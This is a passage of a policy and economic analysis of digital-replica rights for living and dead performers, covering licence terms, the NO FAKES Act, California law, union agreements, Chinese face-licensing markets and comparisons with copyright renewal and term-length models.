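Suppose that 50 people whose replicas have some commercial value die each year. If the rights last 70 years after death, the number of protected personas rises by 50 a year until the first rights expire, then stays at 3,500. If the rights never expire, the number keeps rising by 50 a year.

If a share of the rights lapses each year through disuse, the number of personas still under rights levels off when lapses equal new deaths. With 50 new deaths a year and a 5% lapse rate, that happens at 1,000 personas.

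| Rule | After 10 years | After 70 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term of 10 years | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Fixed term of 70 years | 500 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Never lapses | 500 | 3,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 5% lapse each year | 401 | 972 | 994 | 1,000 |
| 1% lapse each year | 478 | 2,526 | 3,170 | 4,330 |

A 70-year right and an endless one produce the same stock for the first 70 years, but the lapse rate affects it much sooner. That rate also depends on who owns the rights, because a marketplace can cheaply keep hundreds of minor names in some kind of commercial use. If this cut the lapse rate from 5% to 1%, the stock would eventually reach 5,000 instead of 1,000.

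The 50 deaths a year are an assumption, and the table starts from zero personas, whereas the NO FAKES Act would also cover many people who are already dead. Counting personas also exaggerates the commercial difference between the rules, because old personas lose their appeal. If a persona's earning power fades by 4% a year, the 10,000 personas under a perpetual right are together worth about as much as those of 1,250 people who have just died, and the 3,500 under a 70-year term are worth about as much as those of 1,170. The extra 6,500 personas would add only about 6% to the total commercial value, but a historical filmmaker would still have to find 6,500 more owners.

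### When a large stock becomes market power

Market power is the ability to raise prices without losing so many customers that profits fall. If 3,500 personas had 3,500 competing owners, perhaps none of them would have that ability, but a company that owned the ten names everyone wanted in a stock of 200 would. The 45,000 songs that Sony bought are a tiny fraction of the 253 million tracks on streaming services, but they include the hit "Don't Stop Believin'".

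When one company owns replicas that are close substitutes, prices rise. Suppose that an estate licenses a dead comedian's replica to ten producers for $100,000 each, and that three of them would leave if the fee rose to $120,000. The increase would cut the estate's income from $1 million to $840,000, so it keeps the lower price. Now suppose that one company owns the rights to this replica and to a second comedian's, also licensed at $100,000, and that two of the three producers would switch to the second. The increase would then raise the company's income from the ten producers to $1.04 million. The producer who drops out altogether is likely to be a young director on a small budget.

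Living performers could gain from the same merger. In the earlier casting model, suppose that two dead comedians share one audience, which is worth 12 to the producers in total. If separate estates own their replicas, each licenses one film for a fee of 1. A single owner would license only one film, for a fee of 7, and leave the other part to a living actor. But a platform that earns money on every use would want as many films as possible. Whether concentrated ownership reduces roles for newcomers may therefore depend on which company in the chain sets the terms.

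The best evidence of an owner's power would be its share of licensing revenue, measured separately for each group of competing uses, such as narration or leading film roles. This information is scarce because fees vary with the star, the project and the use, as CMG Worldwide tells potential customers, and licensees have little reason to publish them. The number of names on a company's website is a poor substitute, for the same reason that CMG's average contract is so small.

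Exclusive deals between platforms and the owners of large portfolios would be another sign. ElevenLabs did not describe its partnership with CMG as exclusive and said it was also working with other agencies. If a large owner licensed its famous voices to only one platform, producers would find rival platforms less attractive, and a small studio might have to accept the chosen platform's prices for everything else it needed.

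Refusals to license are harder to interpret, since an estate may be respecting what the dead person wanted. A company that refused every request to replicate a performer would probably be following those wishes. If it licensed the replica to its own studio but refused independent filmmakers at any price, it would more likely be protecting its own films.

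## Perpetual licences signed by living performers

The companies that bought the rights to Elvis Presley and Marilyn Monroe paid for names that were already famous. The rights to a newcomer's replica cost far less, because a beginner needs the job, seldom has a lawyer and cannot tell what the replica will be worth in 20 years. The company doesn't know either, but it can sign hundreds of beginners and needs only a few of them to become famous.

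### Releases signed for a first break

Contestants on *America's Got Talent* sign away their publicity rights in perpetuity, including for media not yet invented. In *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism*, Mundy-Jackson examines the show's 2023 release and considers a hypothetical in which the holders of such releases make deepfakes of the people who signed, or sell the releases to someone who would. A broad enough release might allow this. College athletes faced a similar problem before generative AI. In litigation over their likenesses, the NCAA, which runs American college sport, argued that its perpetual rights prevented it from paying even former players.

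Models and actors also sign away rights to single pictures. In *Digital Replicas, Performers’ Livelihoods, and Sex Scenes*, Howes (2019), a SAG-AFTRA lawyer, described members who posed for a $500 test shoot and found that they had signed away an image "for all of time". Some later saw the picture on $15 T-shirts or promoting dozens of brands. Howes stressed that they had lost an image, not their identity. Generative AI makes that distinction less reassuring, since one photograph can now be enough to make a replica. Whether an old release permits this depends on its wording.

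In July 2023, as American actors went on strike, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of their union, SAG-AFTRA, said the film studios wanted to scan background actors for one day's pay and then use the scans forever, on any project. The studios' negotiating body denied this and said its offer limited each scan to the film that had hired the actor.

### Voices recorded for one job and used for another

In 2005 the British voice actor Greg Marston recorded lines for a satnav system under a contract with IBM. Eighteen years later, the *Financial Times* reported, he found his voice on Revoicer, a website that sells synthetic speech. The company told him it had bought the voice from IBM. Marston's contract had given IBM the rights in perpetuity and allowed it to sell the recordings to others, who could now use them to clone his voice.

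The New York voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage took recording jobs from anonymous clients on the freelance site Fiverr for $1,200 and $400. They allege in their lawsuit that the clients said the recordings were for academic research and test radio scripts, and that the AI company Lovo then sold clones of both voices under invented names. In July 2025 a federal judge let their claims under New York's publicity law go ahead. That November, Jennifer Rothman told Popp in an interview for *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?* that she expected the actors to win in the end.

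The two disputes suggest that a performer's position depends more on what the contract allowed than on the job. Marston's problem was the ordinary terms on which he had worked for a known company. Lehrman and Sage could point to promises about use that the buyer had allegedly broken. A young actor who signs a clause covering "any purpose" would be in a position closer to Marston's.

### What an unknown face sells for

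China has the most active market in replicas of living people because its short-drama industry, which makes phone serials with very brief episodes, has moved to AI quickly. Tang (2026) reports in *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses* that a 60-episode series costs about 500,000 to 600,000 yuan with live actors and as little as 200,000 with AI. More than 90% of the 430,000 such dramas released in the first eight months of 2026 were AI-generated.

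Dai Zongqi, a 33-year-old actor with credits and a contract at a big production house, was offered 500 yuan, about $74, to license her face for a year. She had gone weeks without booking a job. Another director gave her a standard agreement and refused to discuss its terms. The retired film star Joey Wang licensed a replica of her younger self to a video game for three years, reportedly for a seven-figure sum. If the sum was in yuan, Wang earned at least 600 times as much per year as Dai was offered. Wang's contract also limited the uses and the age at which she could appear.

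Tang reports that a non-exclusive licence to use an unknown face in one project pays 500 to 1,500 yuan, and that lower-tier actors get 3,000 to 5,000. Producers who buy in bulk can get 50 faces for 10,000 yuan, or 200 yuan each, with perpetual rights to use them in a single drama.

A Shanghai casting agent, whom Tang identifies only as Liu, advises stars to be careful, because they may lose a real role with each licence, but tells beginners to "sell first, earn first". Liu expects prices to fall as producers collect enough faces. Xing Tang, an extra who wants to act, doubts that she could become a star this way and asks what bargaining power she would have left once producers had her likeness and had paid very little for it. Both may be right, since selling makes sense for someone who will probably never be famous but harms the few who will.

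Most sellers do not receive even the small sums. Chinese platforms began offering ordinary people's faces to producers in 2026, and Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026) found that many people who had registered months earlier had received no requests. One platform, ActID, had about 300 people willing to license their image, and two productions had used roughly ten of them, according to The Next Web's *The AI that took their jobs is now renting their faces*. Most AI dramas still use invented faces, which cost nothing to license, and this limits what a producer will pay for an unknown person's face, however long the licence lasts.

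The practice may be spreading. *Is selling an AI version of your face to this microdrama startup* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by an American technology site on an actor's deal with a short-drama startup, and presents the deal as a possible model for Hollywood.

### Whether a performer should be able to sell

Rothman told a House subcommittee in February 2024 that "no one should own another person", and objected to two draft bills that would have let a company control somebody's voice and likeness forever and in any context. She thinks living people should not be able to sell these rights, even if they want to. She told Popp that the law already forbids people to sell their votes or commit themselves to permanent servitude at any price. A replica's owner could also show a person saying and doing things they never agreed to, and the audience could not tell.

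Rothman argues that economic pressure leaves newcomers very little freedom to refuse, because once some employers ask for replica rights, signing becomes a condition of getting work. She worries most about people outside union contracts and those who sign before joining a union. American student-athletes can now sell the use of their identities, and recruiters approach some of them in middle school. A parent could accept what looks like a lot of money and give an agent rights over the child's voice and face that last into adulthood.

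Others would rather regulate the terms than forbid the sale. Howes said in 2019 that performers hardly ever sold their likeness outright and that bad licences were the more practical problem. SAG-AFTRA then had 160,000 members with different plans and was wary of restricting what they could agree to. For replicas, however, Howes wanted limits on what a performer could sign away. A retired actor with no further use for a likeness might reasonably want one large payment, and very famous people can do well from long deals. The basketball player LeBron James signed a lifetime contract with Nike reportedly worth more than $1 billion, about twice what he has earned in salary.

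Producers also have good reasons to want long licences. Investors in a film expect income from it for decades, and distributors will not take on a film that a performer can withdraw. A studio that spends two years building a game around one voice wants to know that the voice will still be available for the sequel. Without that certainty, it may use an invented voice instead, in which case the living performer earns nothing.

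But most of these reasons support permanent rights in a finished work, which a company can have without any right to make new performances. A film's producer needs the rights to the scenes in it, but not permission to put the actor in an unrelated comedy 30 years later. Online games are a harder case, because a character who talks to players gives new performances every day for as long as the game runs.

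Mundy-Jackson proposes that courts refuse to enforce perpetual licences for deepfakes until legislatures say otherwise. The proposal is based on an analogy with human tissue, in which courts have often limited property rights because of the tissue's connection to a person. It would help newcomers only after somebody went to court, whereas a rule that shortened licences automatically would help people who can't afford to sue.

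### The NO FAKES Act's limits for living people

The NO FAKES Act takes a middle course. It would bar people from selling their replica rights while they are alive and limit most licences to ten years. Under the U.S. Senate text, a longer licence would be valid only for its first ten years, so a "perpetual" licence signed at 22 would presumably end at 32 instead of being void from the start. The licence would have to be in writing and include a "reasonably specific description" of how the company will use the replica. The version introduced in May 2026 let an authorised representative sign for an adult, which Rothman had criticised in the previous year's bill. The amended version requires a living adult to sign personally.

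Licences for people under 18 would end after five years or when the person turned 18, whichever came first. A representative could sign for a child only with a court's approval. A parent who licensed a 15-year-old's voice could therefore commit the child for at most three years, which addresses the worst part of Rothman's middle-school example.

These limits apply only to replicas. If an athlete signed a lifetime contract after the Act took effect, the sponsor could make new replicas for ten years but could go on using ordinary photographs for as long as the contract allowed. The rest of the contract would stay in force after the replica licence expired.

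The bill also has four gaps that matter to newcomers:

- **Old contracts.** A company acting under a licence signed before the Act would not be liable under it. Most of the broad releases that performers have already signed would therefore escape the ten-year limit, though state law might still help.
- **Union agreements.** Neither the ten-year limit nor the rules for minors would apply to a licence governed by a collective agreement that "addresses digital replicas". The bill does not require the agreement to address them well.
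- **Repeat signatures.** Nothing in the text stops a company from asking for another ten years when the first licence ends, or clearly rules out an option to renew on the original terms. An option signed at 22 could undo most of the benefit.
- **Finished replicas.** A replica already in a recording, film or transmission could stay in use after the licence ended, in a way consistent with its terms.

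The last of these protects film investors, but AI makes it easy to exploit. Suppose a company may use an actor's replica in shoe advertisements for ten years. In the final month it could generate 5,000 advertisements and release them over the next 30 years. The actor might argue that this exceeded the licence, but whether it did would depend on the wording. Requiring the company to release the work before the licence expired would prevent this without putting any finished film at risk. The exception is probably less useful to the owner of a talking game character, whose lines after the expiry date would be new performances.

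The bill also contains no rules on deleting scans or returning them to the performer, so the company that made them would have an advantage in bidding for the next licence.

### California's contract rule and the union's terms

California took a different approach in A.B. 2602, enacted in September 2024 on the same day as its law on replicas of the dead. Wolff, in *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law*, describes it as a protection against unfair replica contracts. In contracts for personal or professional services, it makes a clause unenforceable if all three of these conditions are met: the clause lets a replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person, it does not describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity, and the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica terms nor a union agreement that covers replicas.

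The clause fails only if all three conditions are true, so one safeguard is enough to keep it enforceable. A studio could sign a 22-year-old with no lawyer to a perpetual licence if it described the uses properly. But the law covers any new replica performance recorded since the start of 2025, even under an older contract. It could therefore help people with old releases whom the federal bill would leave out, at least if their release was part of a contract for services.

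SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film and television agreement, which came out of that year's strike and covered work until the middle of 2026, set no time limit on consent to use a replica but tied that consent to particular productions. A studio that made a replica of an actor for one film had to describe its use there in reasonably specific terms and get separate consent to use it in another. It also had to pay the actor's usual daily rate for the days of work that the replica replaced. Consent continued after the actor's death unless the contract said otherwise.

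Payment for the days a replica replaces probably helps a newcomer more than a limit on how long the licence lasts. If a replica saves a studio three days of an actor's time and the actor is paid for those days, the studio saves on travel and scheduling but not on wages, so it has less reason to replace the actor. This protection covers only union work, however, and a beginner's first jobs are often non-union.

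| Rule | Limit on length | Main condition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act (not law) | 10 years, or 5 for minors | Written licence that describes the uses | Old contracts, union deals and finished replicas |
| California A.B. 2602 | None | Described uses, a lawyer or a union agreement | Deals that are not for services |
| SAG-AFTRA film and television agreement, 2023 | None in years | Consent for each production and pay for days saved | Non-union work |
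| China's Civil Code | None in years | Either side can end a licence with no clear term, on reasonable notice | Most licences with a clear term |

Under the Chinese rule, a person with a good reason can end a licence early even if it has a clear term, although they may have to pay compensation. Dai's experience suggests this right is of little use to someone who must find the misuse and then pay for a lawsuit. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web said that licensing terms are often so vague that nobody can tell who will end up using a face.

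### Copyright's second chance for authors

Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster were 23 when they sold Superman to a comics publisher in 1938 for $130. Copyright law has long tried to help creators in their position, so it is the best available comparison for a limit on replica licences.

The first American attempt to let authors renegotiate was copyright renewal. Copyright lasted 28 years and could be renewed for another 28, which was supposed to give authors a chance to make a better deal once everyone knew what the work was worth. In 1943 the Supreme Court decided that an author could sell the renewal in advance. Publishers then had every reason to ask for both terms at the start, and authors with no bargaining power had little choice, so the renewal failed to protect them. The same could happen with options to renew a replica licence.

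In 1976 the US Congress gave authors who sign away a copyright the right to end the deal after 35 years, and no contract can remove that right. A similar rule for older copyrights applies after 56 years. The author has to give notice two to ten years ahead, and films or other adaptations that already exist can stay in circulation. The rule excludes works made by employees, which leads to long disputes over who counts as one. In 2021, for example, a federal appeals court decided that Victor Miller, who wrote the 1980 film *Friday the 13th*, had not been an employee.

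Paul Heald, who had found few mid-century books on Amazon, later studied what happens when rights return to authors. He compared books whose authors could reclaim their rights with books the original publisher still controlled. Both the 35-year and the 56-year rules made important classes of books significantly more likely to be in print. The largest effect, however, came from the court ruling that old publishing contracts did not cover e-books, which left thousands of authors holding their e-book rights without having to send a notice or meet a deadline.

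Heald's result indicates that original buyers leave some works unused that authors or new publishers are willing to sell, and a studio that has scanned hundreds of unknown actors is likely to neglect most of their replicas too. The strong effect of the e-book ruling also suggests that rights are more useful to creators when they return automatically, as they would after ten years under the NO FAKES Act. But the study measured whether books were on sale, not what their authors earned. And unlike a book, a replica that comes back into use might compete with the performer for work.

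Someone who signs at 22 would get a copyright back at 57 and a replica right at 32. At a 7% discount rate, the years after the thirty-fifth account for about 9% of the present value of a steady income, and the years after the tenth account for about half. If the income fades by 4% a year, those shares fall to about 2% and a third. A ten-year limit therefore returns much more value to the performer than copyright law does, but it also gives buyers more reason to cut their first offer.

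### Would a limit raise newcomers' pay?

Suppose an unknown actor's replica earns a company $200 a year for ten years. After that, one such actor in 100 becomes famous and their replica earns $100,000 a year from then on, while the other 99 replicas earn nothing. At a 7% discount rate, the first ten years are worth about $1,400 today and the chance of later fame about $7,100.

If several companies compete for the actor, a perpetual licence should sell for close to $8,500 and a ten-year licence for close to $1,400, so the ten-year limit would cut the first offer by more than four fifths. British novelists' lump sums rose after the 1814 Copyright Act, which is some reason to take this prediction seriously.

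If only one company is offering work, it can pay $500 for either a perpetual or a time-limited licence, because the actor has no better choice. A time limit would then not lower the actor's pay. An actor who became famous could sell a new licence at 32, when the remaining income would be worth about $1.4 million to a buyer.

Real cases fall between these two. Suppose the years after the tenth are worth F today, and that a newcomer can negotiate a share s of a licence's value while a famous actor can negotiate a share S. A ten-year limit costs the newcomer sF now and brings in SF later on average, so it raises expected pay whenever S is larger than s. This is almost always true, because a famous actor has other offers. If newcomers get 20% and famous actors get 80%, the actor in the example gives up about $1,400 today for a chance worth about $5,700.

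Two things weaken that result. A beginner with rent to pay may value money in ten years' time far less than a company does. Someone who discounts at 15% would value the future share at only 45% of what it is worth to the company, so the star's share would have to be at least 2.2 times the newcomer's for the limit to be worthwhile. At 80% against 20% it still is, but by a smaller margin. The gain also goes to very few people, since 99 out of every 100 actors would receive the lower first payment and nothing afterwards.

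Judging by the Chinese prices, the first payment would probably not fall by much. Dai's one-year offer of 500 yuan is no lower than the bottom rate for a single project, or the 200 yuan per face that bulk buyers pay for perpetual use in one drama. The comparison is rough because the licences differ in scope and cover different people. But if producers put much value on an unknown actor's distant future, perpetual rights should cost more than this.

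In American commercials, shorter terms can benefit performers whom a buyer wants to keep. Howes described performers who work exclusively for a brand under agreements renewed every 21 months, sometimes for as long as 15 years. They can ask for more at each renewal, and she said some ordinary union members had paid for a home and their children's college education this way. Those performers worked under union contracts that set minimum pay. A short-drama producer who can replace an unknown performer with an invented face has no such reason to rehire the performer.

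A ten-year limit would probably raise the average lifetime pay of new performers, mostly by letting the successful ones bargain again. It would do little to raise the typical newcomer's first fee. Paying performers for the days of work that a replica replaces would raise that fee more, and a minimum price might too. New Claw, a platform in Chengdu, already does not let people sell an image for less than 500 yuan, so that they don't undercut each other. But if the minimum price were too high, producers would turn to invented faces.

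## Fixed, renewable and endless terms compared

A ten-year limit on licences would let a performer who becomes famous renegotiate. A performer cannot renegotiate after death, so heirs and buyers keep control for as long as the law allows. Legislators can set a fixed number of years, require owners to renew, or let the right last as long as somebody uses it. Income that arrives decades after death is worth so little today that the choice among these terms should hardly affect who goes into acting. It has more effect on how many dead performers a young director needs permission to use, and on how many keep appearing in new work.

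### How many owners bother to renew

Landes and Posner (2003), in *Indefinitely Renewable Copyright*, found that owners renewed fewer than 11% of the American copyrights registered between 1883 and 1964 and let the rest lapse after 28 years. The renewal fee was 50 cents in 1909 and still only $12 in 1991. Some owners probably forgot, as Landes and Posner acknowledge, but most seem to have thought another 28 years was not worth the trouble.

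Owners renewed about 32% of music copyrights, 8% of book and pamphlet copyrights, and 3% of graphic art copyrights, while film companies renewed 74% of theirs. These figures come from a book by William Patry and appear in Techdirt's *Bureau Of Economic Analysis Shows Why Copyright Terms Should Be Greatly Diminished* (2013).

Landes and Posner used these data to question the usual choice between a limited copyright and a perpetual one. They suggested a first term of about 20 years, after which the owner could pay to renew as often as they liked. A handful of valuable works might then stay under copyright for centuries, but most would enter the public domain much sooner than under present law. They also considered a limit of six ten-year renewals, for a maximum of 80 years.

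The old renewal rates give a rough idea of how long owners might keep replica rights under such a system. If a share R of owners renewed after 28 years, and owners gave up their rights at a constant rate, that rate was −ln(R)/28 a year, or about 9% for books, 4% for music and 1% for films. The table applies those rates to rights that begin at death.

| If estates behaved like owners of | Still renewing after 10 years | After 30 years | After 65 years |
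|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 41% | 7% | 0.3% |
| Music | 67% | 30% | 7% |
| Films | 90% | 72% | 50% |

California's 70-year term would keep all these rights in force throughout. An endless right that owners must renew could therefore leave a young filmmaker with fewer owners to trace than a fixed term does. The reduction may be small, however, if owners renew as often as film studios did. Studios had staff to handle the paperwork, and so do the companies that manage hundreds of dead celebrities. The rates for films and music are close to the 1% and 5% that gave such different totals in the earlier calculation of how many names would stay under rights.

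Renewal is a crude measure of value even when owners apply for it. American works from 1930 that entered the public domain in 2026 had stayed under copyright that long only because somebody renewed them. Yet most such works are neither famous nor profitable, according to Authors Alliance's *The Value of Public Domain Day*.

### Pollock's estimate of the best copyright term

Landes and Posner left the length of protection to owners, while the economist Rufus Pollock tried to calculate a single best term. In *Forever Minus a Day* (2009), he put it at about 15 years, with a 99% confidence interval extending to 38 years.

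The model counts what the public gains from every existing work, and subtracts the loss on works still under copyright, whose higher prices put some people off. A longer term should bring in more works, but it also prolongs the loss on all the works that people would have created anyway. The best term, S, is the one at which another year's gain just equals its loss. With continuous discounting, the condition is:

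e^(−rS) × (r + δ)/(1 − e^(−(r+δ)S)) × [1 − α(1 − e^(−δS))]/δ = α/(sγ)

Here r is the discount rate, δ is the yearly rate at which works lose their appeal, and α is the share of a work's possible value that the public loses while it is under copyright. The supply elasticity is s, and γ is the value of a work that is only just worth making, relative to the average work. The left side is the gain from extra works, which shrinks as the term grows because the added income arrives later.

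In a talk on an earlier version, Pollock (2008) gave central values of 6% for r, 5% for δ, 12.5% for α, 1 for s and 0.129 for γ. Less favourable assumptions about fading, discounting and losses cut the best term to 6.5 years, while the most favourable raised it to 51.8. Pollock had almost no data on how supply responds to revenue. Telang and Waldfogel's range for that response in Indian films, 0.2 to 0.7, would shorten the best term to between about four and 12 years if the other values stayed the same.

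Pollock's figure does not transfer directly to replicas. The copyright term in the model starts when the work appears, whereas a post-mortem right starts when the performer can no longer respond to income. If the response is close to zero, the formula gives almost no term. But the best argument for estates is that every new replica performance costs money to make, and Pollock deliberately left out later investment. The model also leaves out the cost of reusing old works, which is a reason for a shorter term. It does not include living performers who might lose parts to replicas of dead ones, so it cannot settle the question that matters most to newcomers.

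### The NO FAKES Act's rule from death to year 70

The NO FAKES Act would give post-mortem rights a short automatic term that can be renewed, with a limit on the total length. James Earl Jones died in September 2024, so these terms would apply to his estate if the bill became law in the next few years.

| Date | What happens to the right |
|---|---|
| September 2024 to September 2034 | The estate holds the right without filing anything or using his voice |
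| September 2032 to September 2034 | To keep the right, the estate must show authorised public use in this period and file a notice |
| September 2034 | The right ends, or continues for five years |
| Every five years until September 2089 | The estate must pass the same test, using the two years before each deadline |
| September 2094 | The right ends, whatever use the estate is making of it |

An estate that wanted all 70 years would have to renew 12 times. Each time, it would have to state under penalty of perjury that the use took place, and it might have to pay a filing fee.

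The Act's public directory of renewed rights fits an argument by Landes and Posner, who say Homer's heirs can't be found today because nobody kept a register. Land titles last for centuries without this problem because buyers can look them up. With the directory, a student filmmaker could reliably check whether the rights to a star who died 30 years ago had been renewed, which Tennessee's law does not make possible.

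Under the U.S. Senate text, estates of people who died ten or more years before enactment would have only one chance to register, no later than 90 days after the Act takes effect. Families without a lawyer would probably miss that deadline, while a company with a large portfolio would not.

The 70-year ceiling would still apply to James Dean, Marilyn Monroe and Elvis Presley. Dean, who died in 1955, is already past it. Monroe's federal right would end in 2032 and Presley's in 2047. Landes and Posner warn that any fixed end date encourages owners of valuable rights to lobby for more time, as Disney did before the 1998 copyright extension. They expected unlimited renewal to remove most of that incentive, because paying a fee is cheaper than changing the law. A ceiling keeps the incentive, and the owner of Monroe's rights would have reason to lobby within a few years.

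The version the Judiciary Committee sent to the Senate in June also keeps the exception for older state claims, so Presley's estate could lose its federal right in 2047 and still sue under Tennessee law.

### When an old film counts as use

The June version also made the test of recent use much easier to pass. If a recording or film in which the person is readily identifiable is commercially available, that now counts as "active and authorized public use". The estate does not need to have made a replica or anything else, so a studio that keeps an old film on sale could satisfy the test for heirs who own no share in the film.

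The text sets no minimum number of sales or plays, so a song that ten people streamed last year would apparently count. For almost any performer whose work is still online, the only real hurdle is filing a notice every five years. This weakens the expectation, which was reasonable under the May version of the bill, that most estates would lose the right for lack of recent use.

The change would hurt some newcomers and help others. Directors and game designers would find fewer forgotten performers free to use, since a diligent manager could renew the rights to thousands of names without finding work for any of them. Living performers would benefit because an estate would not have to market a replica just to protect its claim.

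### Rights that last only while somebody uses them

Tennessee's rule puts more pressure on an estate, because two years without commercial use can end the right. The No AI FRAUD Act, a House bill of January 2024 that never became law, would have applied much the same rule nationally. Under the bill, the right would also have ended when all the heirs and later owners had died. Selling the right to a company would have made that limit meaningless, because companies do not die.

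Trademarks are the closest existing model, because they have no final expiry date but lapse without use. Landes and Posner found that owners renewed about 27% of American trademarks each time they came due, usually after 20 years, and that the average trademark had an economic life of roughly 15 years. Most replica rights under Tennessee's rule would probably also be short-lived, but the ones that last matter most. Bayer registered its trademark in 1908 and Ford in 1909, and rights to a name as famous as Presley's could last as long.

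An estate can keep its right under Tennessee law by licensing T-shirts, which takes no work from actors. If legislators accepted only replica performances as proof of use, so that more rights would lapse, the cheapest way for an estate to keep its right would be to license a short advert or a few lines of narration, the kind of job with which many voice actors start. If 1,000 estates each did this once every five years, replicas would take up to 200 jobs a year. Under a two-year rule, they would take up to 500.

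Those numbers are small beside SAG-AFTRA's membership. The larger effect would probably come later, because once an estate has paid for a good voice model in order to pass the test, another licence costs it almost nothing and it has a reason to look for customers.

A renewal fee could let rights in forgotten names lapse without requiring owners to use them. Landes and Posner estimated that a 10% increase in the copyright renewal fee, after inflation, reduced renewals by 2.2%. If that response held for much larger changes, halving the number of renewals would take a fee about 23 times as high. The fee could also rise over time. If the first of the Act's 12 renewals cost $100 and the fee doubled each time, the last would cost $204,800. The heirs of a little-known actor would stop renewing long before then, while an estate earning $1 million a year could easily afford to continue.

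### Short terms and stars who are still popular

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office recommended a much shorter initial term, under 20 years, if Congress wanted post-mortem protection at all. It was open to an extension for a persona still in commercial use, which would bring back the incentive to keep using the persona commercially.

A short term without extensions would suit anyone who wants to put a dead star in a film. It could be worse for living actors, because the star would become free to use while audiences still cared. Suppose, in the earlier casting model, that a star's total draw is 30 at death and fades by 4% a year, and that the replica costs nothing to build. Under free use, four of the ten films would cast the star after ten years, two would after 20 years, and none would after about 45. An exclusive owner would license the star to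 only one film until the draw became too weak for any. In this example, a 70-year right and a perpetual one have the same effect on casting, but when a ten-year right expired, newcomers would at first lose three more parts a year than under either.

The result reverses if nobody would pay to build a replica without exclusive rights, and the length of the right makes no difference if the star's draw never falls with use. But the result shows why the best term for a young director may be bad for a young actor.

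The table compares the rules by how long they last and how much they push an estate to keep a name in circulation.

| Rule | First period | What extends it | Latest end | Pressure to keep using the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 10 years after death | Commercial use, with no two-year gap | None | Constant, but merchandise is enough |
| No AI FRAUD Act (not law) | 10 years after death | Commercial use, while an heir or owner survives | None | Constant |
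| NO FAKES Act (not law) | 10 years after death | Recent public use and a notice every 5 years | 70 years after death | Low if any recording is on sale |
| Copyright Office's fallback | Under 20 years after death | Perhaps continued commercial use | A limit it did not specify | Depends on the extension |
| Landes and Posner's plan for copyright | About 20 years from registration | A fee | 80 years, or none | None |

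Landes and Posner preferred to apply unlimited renewal only to new copyrights, because extending an old one starts to burden the public almost at once. The NO FAKES Act, by contrast, would create rights in people who are already dead. A version limited to future deaths would leave stars who have already died to state law, which gives some of them no protection and others an endless right.

### Performers who want no replica at all

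All these rules assume that somebody wants to use the dead person's likeness. Gilden and Subotnik, in *Digital Replica Rights and Postmortem Policy Levers*, object that the NO FAKES Act would give everyone a post-mortem right for ten years without a clear way to opt out. Their example is Robin Williams, who did not want anyone to exploit his voice or likeness commercially after his death. Before he died in 2014, he arranged to restrict the use of his image for 25 years.

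A person with a lawyer can do something similar by leaving the right to a trust with instructions to refuse every licence. Most people do not plan that far ahead, and many die without a will. Their relatives would inherit the right and could license or sell it, whatever the dead person had wanted. Gilden and Subotnik also ask who would decide if the heirs disagreed.

A strict use test makes this problem worse. An estate that respected a performer's wish not to be replicated would have no use to show, so it would lose the right after ten years, and strangers could then make the replica. The June version of the Act avoids this for film stars such as Williams, whose old films would count as use. It does not help the family of a stage actor who left no recordings on sale. They could keep the power to refuse replicas only by putting the actor's likeness before the public.

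Congress could fix this by letting people register a refusal that lasts for a fixed number of years, needs no proof of use and binds their heirs. Living performers would gain whenever a star registered one, because no estate could offer that star's replica to a producer. Filmmakers would lose the chance to cast the star in new roles, but the Act's exemption for biography could still apply.

### Payment without a veto

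An endless right can entitle its holder to payment without the power to refuse permission. The playwright J. M. Barrie gave the rights in *Peter Pan* to Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, in 1929. After the British copyright expired at the end of 1987, Parliament gave the hospital a permanent right to royalties from performances and publications of the play in the United Kingdom. The hospital cannot stop a production or choose who stages it.

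A similar rule for replicas would remove the risk that an estate ignores a student's request or licenses only its own studio. It could also protect jobs. In the casting model's simplest case, two of the ten producers use a free replica. A royalty of 1 on each film would make the replica unprofitable for one of them, so nine newcomers would work, as they do when an estate has exclusive control. In the case where a star's draw never falls with use, an estate would license all ten films, but a royalty above 5 would leave all ten parts to living actors.

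Setting the rate would be difficult, because a royalty high enough to change a studio's casting would be far too high for a student. A percentage of the film's budget would be fairer to small productions than a flat fee. Either would still leave the family unable to prevent a role the dead person would have hated. Barrie's gift is a poor guide to that problem because it concerned a play, which cannot be humiliated as a person can.

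Some countries also charge for using works whose copyright has expired, an arrangement lawyers call the paying public domain. Argentina introduced such a fee in 1958 and put the money into a national arts fund that gave artists grants and loans. Italy had a scheme too but abolished it in the 1990s. These fees make reprinting or performing old works more expensive for new publishers and theatre companies as well as for established ones.

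For replicas, the most useful part of the idea may be where the money goes. A perpetual royalty paid to an estate would reward the descendants of someone who had already succeeded. If it instead went into a fund for first productions, or for the wages of performers in their first professional roles, it would make replicas of dead stars more expensive to hire and unknown performers cheaper.
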